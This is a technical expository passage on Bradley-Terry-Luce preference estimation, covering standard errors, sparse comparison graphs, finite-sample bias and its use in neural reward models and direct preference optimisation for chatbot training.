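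One comparison of a and b provides information p(1-p), the second derivative found earlier, so m comparisons of the pair provide mp(1-p). The standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√(mp(1-p)). With p = 0.7 and 100 comparisons, the information is 21 and the standard error is 0.22. If the estimate equaled the true gap of 0.85, its 95% confidence interval would be 0.42 to 1.28, which corresponds to win probabilities from 60% to 78%.

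| Probability that a wins | Utility gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 476 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.048 | 2,105 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

When one item wins almost every comparison against another, the size of their utility gap is hard to estimate because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Raising the gap from 4 to 5 increases the win probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so a small error in the observed win share causes a large error in the estimated gap.

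### Comparisons as an electrical network

With n alternatives, the second derivatives form an n × n matrix. Each pair has weight c(a,b) = m(a,b) p(a,b)(1 - p(a,b)). The diagonal entry for a is the sum of c(a,b) over all its opponents b, and the entry for a and b is -c(a,b). A matrix built this way from a network's link weights is called a *weighted graph Laplacian*. Each row sums to zero because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the likelihood. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, so statisticians use the *pseudoinverse*, which inverts it for utilities that sum to zero.

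Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each compared pair is a wire with conductance c(a,b). The large-sample variance of û(a) - û(b) is then the electrical resistance between a and b. This variance adds up along a chain of comparisons, and parallel routes lower it.

In the taste test, nobody compared variations 3 and 4 directly, but four wires connect each of them to both variations 1 and 2, and a fifth connects 1 to 2. With the fitted probabilities, the resistance between 3 and 4 is 0.082, so their estimated utility gap of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.29. This gives a 95% interval of 48% to 74% for the probability that variation 3 beats variation 4. All 372 comparisons determine the gap about as precisely as 51 direct comparisons would.

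### Large samples with a fixed number of alternatives

If n stays fixed and every compared pair meets more and more often, the distribution of the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance equal to the pseudoinverse of the information matrix. This property is called *asymptotic normality*, and Wu and colleagues credit Dykstra with proving it for this model in 1960. Near the minimum the loss is almost quadratic, so the error is approximately the pseudoinverse times the vector of surprises, where each alternative's surprise is its observed wins minus its expected wins. The surprises are sums of independent terms, so they are approximately normal by the central limit theorem. Li and Xu note that the classical theory doesn't establish how accurate the approximation is in a finite sample.

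Suppose n alternatives have nearly equal utilities and the pairs come from uniform sampling. Each pair then meets about 2m/(n(n-1)) times, and each comparison carries information 1/4, so every wire has conductance m/(2n(n-1)). The resistance between two nodes of a complete network with equal conductances c is 2/(nc). The variance of any utility difference is therefore

4(n-1)/m.

For 100 alternatives and a standard error of 0.1 on each utility gap, m must be 39,600, which is 8 comparisons per pair, or 792 per alternative. Measuring all 4,950 gaps separately to the same precision would take 400 comparisons each, or 1.98 million in total. The BTL model needs one-fiftieth as many because it uses indirect evidence, but that evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that utility gaps add.

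A standard error of 0.1 is often too large to rank close competitors. The Chatbot Arena data set has 136,000 comparisons of 53 chatbots, which would give a standard error of about 0.04 if the comparisons were evenly spread and the chatbots nearly equal. But on Arena's more recent leaderboard, the top model is only 0.32 above the 20th, so neighbours are on average 0.017 apart. With 53 models, it would take about 2.9 million comparisons for a gap of 0.017 to be twice its standard error.

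### The sandwich variance

When the BTL model is false, the estimate still approaches the minimiser of the population loss, provided one exists. But the usual standard errors are wrong, because they assume the randomness of the answers matches the fitted probabilities.

Let q(a,b) be the fitted probability at that minimiser and π(a,b) the probability of drawing the pair. Two Laplacians now matter:

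- H, with weights π(a,b) q(1-q), is the curvature of the population loss.
- J, with weights π(a,b) [p(1-p) + (p-q)²], is the variance of the loss's derivative for one random comparison.

The covariance of the estimate is approximately

(1/m) H⁺ J H⁺,

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. Statisticians call this a *sandwich* because J lies between two copies of H⁺. If the model is true, then q = p and J = H, and the expression reduces to H⁺/m, the usual formula. If the analyst fixes the number of comparisons per pair in advance, the term (p-q)² drops out of J.

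The difference is modest in the earlier example with p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.9. The table assumes 1,000 comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs.

| Utility gap | Value in the limit | Usual standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| b above a | 0.15 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| a above c | 1.03 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| b above c | 1.17 | 0.102 | 0.093 |

The usual formula overstates the error for b and c, whose answers are more predictable than the fitted 76% implies. It understates the error for a and c. Neither formula indicates that a majority prefers a to b. After about 1,700 comparisons, b's lead over a is typically twice its standard error, and more data make the lead look more certain.

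The analyst can estimate J by replacing its bracket with the squared difference between each answer (1 or 0) and its fitted probability. This assumes the answers are independent. If each rater gives several answers, the analyst first sums each rater's derivatives and treats the raters as the independent units.

### Growing numbers of alternatives

Simons and Yao contrast their growing tournaments, in which all pairs meet equally often, with the Neyman-Scott problem, where each new unit brings its own unknown and only a fixed number of observations, and maximum likelihood never converges to the truth. In a tournament, each new player brings an unknown but also adds a game for every existing player. If the players are nearly equal and each pair meets once, the variance formula above becomes 8/n for n players, so the standard error is 0.28 with 100 players and 0.09 with 1,000.

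Most large data sets leave out most pairs. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) proved that somewhat more than order n log n randomly chosen comparisons are enough to recover the strengths. Their method simulates a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and scores each alternative by how often the walk visits it. In their simulations, this method and maximum likelihood had almost the same error. They report that Hajek and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee for maximum likelihood.

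The logarithm appears because random pairing can leave some alternatives with no comparisons. If 1,000 players have an average of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 random opponents each, each player has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having none. About one player would then have no games, and no method could rank that player.

Negahban and colleagues bound the total error over all alternatives, which can be small even if a few estimates are badly wrong. Han, Ye and colleagues proved in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) that even the largest error goes to zero if each alternative is compared with at least about (log n)³ randomly chosen others. Their proof starts from the most overrated and the most underrated alternative and builds a set around each by following comparisons to alternatives with similar errors. Once each set contains more than half of all alternatives, the two sets overlap,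 so the two extreme errors must be close.

The estimate converges slowly. In simulations with equally strong players, the largest relative error in any player's estimated strength averaged 48% for 1,000 players with 330 opponents each, and still averaged 32% for 15,000 players with 889 opponents each.

Their proof of asymptotic normality requires a much denser schedule, in which the share of pairs that meet shrinks more slowly than (log n)^(1/5)/n^(1/10), which is still 0.74 at n = 1,000. The simulations suggest that far fewer comparisons are enough. With 500 equal players and about 56 opponents each, the 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time. Fang and colleagues report that later proofs reduced the requirement to on the order of log n opponents per player for convergence and a power of log n for normality.

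These results for sparse data assume that all pairs are about equally likely to meet. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, allowed any connected schedule, but their error bound grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of opponents. Han, Luo and Xu removed that ratio. They use the *spectral gap* λ₂, which is the measure κ of Bong and Rinaldo with each pair weighted by m(a,b) alone, so it too is small when few comparisons link some group to the rest. If λ₂ grows faster than (log n)², then with probability at least 1 - 1/n² the error in every utility gap is at most a constant times

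√(R(a,b) log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where R(a,b) is the resistance between a and b. Extra comparisons of some pairs can therefore be distributed as unevenly as one likes.

In a well-connected schedule where each pair meets at most once, the resistance between a and b depends mostly on how many opponents each has met. If the alternatives are nearly equal, the variance of the estimated gap between a and b is about 4/d(a) + 4/d(b), where d is the number of opponents. A new player who has met 25 opponents therefore has a standard error of about 0.4 relative to a well-established player, however many games the others have played among themselves.

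If utility is a weighted sum of features with k free weights, the number of comparisons needed depends on k rather than on the number of alternatives. An identity that Li and Xu use implies that, when preferences are near 50%, the variance of the estimated utility gap, averaged over the m comparisons made, is 4k/m. Giving each of n alternatives its own utility is the case k = n - 1. With ten weights, 4,000 comparisons give a typical standard error of 0.1, whether there are a hundred alternatives or a million. This holds only if utility really is a weighted sum of those features.

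### Limits on the utility gaps

All these guarantees restrict the utility gaps, because the information in a comparison shrinks roughly as exp(-gap). Li and Xu prove that without such a restriction, every estimator has infinite worst-case squared error, however large the sample.

According to Han, Ye and colleagues, Simons and Yao's proof of normality requires M, the odds that the strongest alternative beats the weakest, to grow more slowly than n^(1/10)/(log n)^(1/5). That bound rises only from 1.4 at n = 1,000 to 2.4 at n = 1,000,000. Han, Ye and colleagues also let M grow in their own theorems, but this requires a denser schedule of comparisons. But when they simulated complete round robins among 100 players with M = 100, the 95% intervals contained the true gap 94.8% to 95.4% of the time, so the method seems to work under much weaker conditions than the proofs assume.

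Negahban and colleagues treat M as a constant, although the sample they require grows as the fifth power of M. They argue that an alternative far stronger than the rest would win almost every time and could be set aside. Han, Luo and Xu also assume that all utility gaps stay bounded as n grows, though they expect that the gaps could be allowed to grow slowly.

Li and Xu bound only the gaps between alternatives that the study compares directly, so a study can use fewer comparisons by linking distant alternatives through intermediate ones. Suppose a and b are 6 units apart. Measuring the gap directly with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,500 comparisons, because b almost never wins. With two intermediate alternatives spaced 2 units apart, the same precision takes about 8,600 comparisons, split equally among the three steps.

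### Bias in finite samples

The maximum likelihood estimate also has a *bias*, meaning that its average over repeated samples differs from the true value. The bias comes from the curvature of the logistic function. With two alternatives, the fitted probability equals the observed win share, which is correct on average. But for positive gaps the logistic curve bends downward, so overestimating the gap raises the fitted probability less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For the fitted probability to be right on average, the estimated gap has to be too large on average. A second-order expansion gives a bias of about

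(p - 1/2)/(mp(1-p)).

With p = 0.7 and 100 comparisons, this bias is 0.0095, less than a twentieth of the standard error. The bias shrinks as 1/m and the standard error only as 1/√m, so with a fixed number of alternatives the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison. The expansion ignores samples with no finite estimate. In the earlier example of 20 comparisons at p = 0.95, discarding those samples reversed the direction of the bias.

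With many alternatives, the bias can exceed the standard error. Han, Luo and Xu study a schedule in which two alternatives, with utilities log 2 and -log 2, never meet but each face all of the other n - 2 alternatives L times. The others all have utility zero and meet nobody else. A test with two questions and many students has this structure. The error in the estimated gap between the two is approximately

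3Z/√((n-2)L) + 3/(4L),

where Z is a standard normal variable. More opponents reduce the random error but leave the bias of 3/(4L) unchanged, because each opponent's own utility still rests on only 2L comparisons. With n = 10,000 and L = 100, the standard error is 0.003 and the bias is 0.0075. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true gap only about 29% of the time, despite two million comparisons.

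Yan attributes the bias in estimates of home advantage to a similar mismatch. Every game helps to estimate the single home effect, so the random error in that estimate shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates of the teams' utilities.

Firth's correction removes the leading part of the bias. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Li and Xu's guarantee of near-optimal accuracy for every compared pair without this correction requires a sample that grows as k², while k^(3/2) is enough to ensure that an estimate exists. A study can therefore be large enough to yield a unique finite estimate but too small for its standard errors to be reliable.

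## What changes when the utility function is a neural network?

The loss is still the BTL cross-entropy, but training minimizes it over the functions a network can compute instead of over a separate utility for each item. The data are also much further from the infinite-data limit. A reward model has billions of weights, and developers usually fit it to tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, with most pairs judged only once.

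### How a reward model scores a response

Developers start from a trained language model, which turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of a few thousand numbers, the *final hidden state* h(x,y). They then attach a *score head*, a vector w of weights, so that the score is

r(x,y) = w · h(x,y).

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) describes this as the typical design. Each training step scores both responses in every comparison in a batch, then adjusts w and the language model's weights to reduce the loss.

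The gradient with respect to w shows what replaces the score equations. One comparison contributes -(1 - σ(gap)) × (h(winner) - h(loser)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. Setting the sum to zero gives

Σ_i h(winner_i) = Σ_i [ σ(gap_i) h(winner_i) + (1 - σ(gap_i)) h(loser_i) ].

The winners' hidden states must add up to the total that the fitted probabilities predict. If h had one entry per response, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, these totals would be win counts, and each response's expected wins would again equal its observed wins. With shared features, the fitted model can overestimate one response's wins and underestimate another's, as long as the errors cancel in the total.

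Estimation depends on sharing parameters across responses, because N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Suppose that in 100 of these pairs, the network's features differ only in that one response contains a worked example, and that this response wins 60 times. The fitted utility gap is then log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 for every one of these pairs, although each pair was judged only once. The estimate is good if the pairs are also alike in what raters care about.

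### The limit with a restricted set of functions

The population loss is still an average entropy plus an average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up. It depends on the raters only through the comparison probabilities, so a larger network can't recover strengths of preference that those probabilities don't reflect.

The network recovers the true utilities only if some setting of its weights reproduces them and training finds that setting, which isn't guaranteed because the loss is no longer convex in the weights. Sun and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for networks that take a fixed embedding of the text (a list of d numbers) as input. They assume that the true utility is a smooth function of the embedding and that training ends close enough to the lowest achievable loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the fitted probabilities shrinks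 like n^(-c/(c+d)), where n is the number of comparisons and c measures how smooth the utility function is. With c = 4 and d = 2,000, halving the bound would take more than 10^150 times as many comparisons. Reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than 2,000 directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

Most pairs of responses to a prompt are never compared. A developer typically samples two responses per prompt from a chatbot and collects one answer, so the scores for other responses depend on how well the network generalises. Hong and colleagues measured this by using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the raters, so that they knew the true preferences. They then compared the order of the new model's scores with ArmoRM's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On new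 prompts, τ was 0.705 when the responses came from the same language models as in training and 0.587 when they came from other language models. Leaving ties aside, this means the share of pairs in the correct order fell from 85% to 79%.

Both responses in a comparison also answer the same prompt. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so each prompt has its own free constant, as does each of two leagues whose teams never play each other. If the network scores an answer to one prompt 3 and an answer to another prompt 1, that doesn't mean the first answer is better, because the comparisons don't constrain the difference. Sun and colleagues suggest also asking raters to compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another, though raters would then have to decide how to compare, for example, a good poem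 with a good proof.

### Why the training loss has no minimiser

If each response appears in one comparison, the data can't contain a loop of wins, so some assignment of scores puts every winner ahead of its loser. Suppose that the network is flexible enough to compute such scores, and let g > 0 be the smallest gap. Multiplying the score head by s multiplies every gap by s, so the training loss is at most

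log(1 + exp(-sg)),

which goes to zero as s grows. No finite weights give a loss of exactly zero, so the training loss has no minimiser. This is the complete separation described earlier, and it arises here whether or not the raters are consistent.

The population loss may still have a minimiser. If every comparison probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, Ford's condition holds for each prompt, and the best utilities are finite. For example, if raters prefer a to b 70% of the time, the correct utility gap is 0.85. But if the training data contain only one answer about this pair, a network that memorises it keeps widening the gap in the direction of that answer. Once the fitted probability of the recorded answer reaches 0.999, the expected loss on a second answer about the same pair is 2.90, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.61 for the true probability.

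A network with few relevant features can't do this. In the example with 100 similar pairs, no setting of the weights can put the winner ahead in every pair, so the gap stays at 0.41. The danger therefore depends on how well the network can distinguish between inputs, and language models can distinguish between almost any two texts.

### What keeps the scores finite

Short training is the simplest limit on how large the scores grow. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) gives a typical recipe of two passes through 70,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 550 steps, so each pair is used in only two weight updates. This is early stopping, and the size of the final scores depends on the number and size of the steps.

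The same recipe uses AdamW, an optimiser that can shrink every weight slightly at each step. This *weight decay* acts much like a ridge penalty. A true ridge penalty on all the weights guarantees that a minimiser exists, as it does when each item has its own utility, but there may be more than one because the loss isn't convex in the weights.

Hong and colleagues propose *score centring*, which adds a penalty that grows as the sum of the scores in a batch moves away from zero. They trace poor generalisation to hidden states whose lengths vary too much, which produces extreme scores, and the penalty is meant to discourage such scores. But if the winner of each pair scores d/2 and the loser scores -d/2, the sum is zero however large d is. A network flexible enough to score every pair this way can still push the loss towards zero by increasing d, so centring does not restore a minimiser. Any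 benefit must come from the penalty's effect on the path training takes before it stops.

The penalty was tested on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 using RM-Bench, a set of response pairs graded by difficulty. In the hard pairs, the better response differs only subtly from the worse one.

| Penalty strength | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
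| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty hardly changed overall accuracy. It raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade because, in earlier work, accuracy on hard pairs best predicted how well a chatbot trained on the reward model would perform.

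Their reinforcement-learning experiments support this to some extent. They trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-1.5B, once against a plain reward model and once against a centred one, again using ArmoRM as the true standard. Both versions kept gaining reward from the model they trained against. But by ArmoRM's scores, the version trained against the plain model stopped improving in the second half of training, while the other continued to improve. A rise in the estimated reward without a rise in the true one is called *over-optimisation*. In a further run with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, centring shortened the chatbot's answers by 39% and slightly raised its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, from 8.4% to 9.0%.

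*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient for the score head has length (1 - σ(gap)) × |h(winner) - h(loser)|. Two responses with similar hidden states, such as a correct program and a copy with one fatal bug, therefore cause only a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. In training on 80,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench by more than 5% in some settings. The division also changes each pair's weight, so it changes the infinite-data limit whenever the network can't fit all the comparison probabilities, just as uneven sampling does.

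A *variational penalty* limits each gap directly. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network to output a whole distribution over the preference probability for a pair, and penalise it for departing from a uniform prior. The network also reads N example comparisons that illustrate the criterion to apply, and the penalty has weight λ/N. They prove that the loss for one pair then has a unique minimum, at a preference probability of

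(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

The utility gap is log(1 + N/λ), which for λ = 1 is 0.69 with one example and 2.83 with sixteen. Estimating the gap from N/λ straight wins, with one win added for each side, gives the same value. The proof assumes the outputs for each pair can be set independently, so it gives the gap that training on each pair pushes a shared network toward, which may differ from the gap the network learns. The examples are also not repeated judgments of the same pair, so the finite gap reflects the chosen schedule more than evidence about that pair.

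### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on the comparisons. DPO is also maximum likelihood estimation under the BTL model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) reviews the derivation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a *reference model*, the chatbot before this stage of training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. If π can be any distribution, the optimum is

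π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from every utility gap and comparisons can't determine it. DPO therefore puts û(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] into the BTL loss and adjusts the chatbot's weights to minimise that loss.

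Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so an ordinary classifier could replace the BTL loss. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but the formula for the optimum also depends on the size of the utility gaps. Doubling every gap changes the chatbot in the same way as halving β.

If the BTL model is true and π is unrestricted, unlimited data lead to

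π(a|x)/π(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) × [p(a,b)/(1 - p(a,b))]^(1/β),

an equation that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use to study near-ties. An even preference leaves the reference ratio alone. With β = 0.1, a 70% preference multiplies it by about 4,800 and a 90% preference by 3.5 billion. These are extreme changes, but they are finite.

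### Does a certain preference drive a response's probability to zero?

Fisch and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Azar and colleagues, say that if p(a,b) = 1, the BTL model requires an infinite utility gap, so the probability of b must be zero for every finite β. The term meant to keep the chatbot near the reference model would not prevent this.

The argument assumes that the fit reproduces p(a,b) = 1 exactly, which it need not do. In an earlier example, with p(a,b) = 1, p(a,c) = 0.9, p(b,c) = 0.7 and all pairs equally common, the maximum likelihood utilities put a 2.70 above b and b 0.56 above c. If these are the only three responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one third, DPO gives b a probability of 6.1% at β = 1, 0.45% at β = 0.5 and about two in a trillion at β = 0.1. The last probability is effectively zero, but this is partly because β is small, not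 only because the preference is certain.

The conclusion holds whenever one group of responses wins every comparison with the rest, because β then affects only how fast the losing group's probability goes to zero. Fisch and colleagues' formal result assumes an extreme case of this, in which no response appears in more than one pair and each has its own parameter. They argue that real data come close, since most pairs are labeled only once or a few times and the chatbot has billions of weights. This argument is fair for a finite training set, but it applies less well to the population loss, where a second rater might disagree with the first.

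Developers can remove that disagreement themselves. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar quality before DPO, and Qwen2, whose developers used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses. Labels chosen by a reward model follow its scores without noise, so if the chatbot can match those scores, the loss has no minimiser even with unlimited pairs.

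Chen and colleagues tried adding close pairs back in a translation task. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, then paired the best with the worst and the two closest in quality with each other. Including the close pairs kept the chatbot nearer to the reference model but made its translations worse. Two extensions of the BTL model that treat these pairs as ties avoided the loss of quality.

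The probability of the winning responses can fall toward zero along with that of the losing ones, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two, not on how much probability goes to responses outside the data. For one comparison with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns both responses the same probability, a chatbot that gives the winner 60% and the loser 10% has a loss of 0.61. A chatbot that gives the winner 0.1%, the loser one in a trillion, and some unrelated text the rest has a lower loss, 0.12.

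Fisch and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds a penalty for moving probability away from responses the reference model would give, which makes the best gap finite in a simplified setting. The other, *distillation*, first trains a reward model and then fits the chatbot's log-ratios to the reward model's score gaps by least squares. They tested both on summaries, using training sets of 30,000 comparisons that varied in how often the longer summary won. When shorter summaries won at least half the time, every method with distillation beat DPO. The penalty alone brought no benefit over distillation, so infinite gaps were probably not DPO's only problem. The target scores in distillation are finite largely because the reward model's training stopped, so the choice of scale is now made when training the reward model.

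### When the chatbot can't express the true utilities

If the network is too restricted to express the true utilities, DPO can't recover them, even when the BTL model is exactly right and the number of answers is unlimited. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then picks, from the utilities the chatbot can express, those whose choice probabilities have the smallest average divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared.

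In one example, responses a, b and c have true utilities 2, 3 and 1. The chatbot has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(-θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Relative to c, the utilities it can represent are βθ for a and -βθ for b, so raising one always lowers the other. If nearly all comparisons are between a and c, the best fit is βθ = 1, which gives the correct utility difference between a and c but ranks b, the best response, last. With β = 1, this fit lowers the average true utility of the chatbot's answers from 2 to 1.85.

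Comparing all three pairs equally often doesn't fully solve the problem. The score equation then gives βθ = -0.43, which ranks b first but puts c ahead of a, although a beats c 73% of the time. The Borda order is b, a, c, so the Borda theorem fails here even though the BTL model is true and all pairs are equally common. Its proof uses a separate score equation for each alternative, but this chatbot has one equation for all three. If a and c are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs, a moves to the top and b to the bottom.

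The same reasoning applies to reward models. A reward model ranks the responses to a prompt in exact Borda order only if the network can adjust each response's score independently, or can at least express the unrestricted solution, and the pairs are sampled suitably.

Gopalan and colleagues argue that training a reward model first avoids DPO's failure, because reinforcement learning with the correct reward can't lower the average reward, however restricted the chatbot is. Their argument assumes the reward model has learned the correct reward. A reward model with too few relevant features makes the same kind of compromise as the chatbot in the example.

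The same paper proposes a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the utility of each response in the training data. A penalty confines the offsets to changes that, to a first approximation, would not alter the best chatbot. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 was trained on general preference data and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. The gains are consistent with DPO's utilities being too restricted, but the offsets can also absorb noise in single answers, which would help even if the chatbot were already flexible enough.
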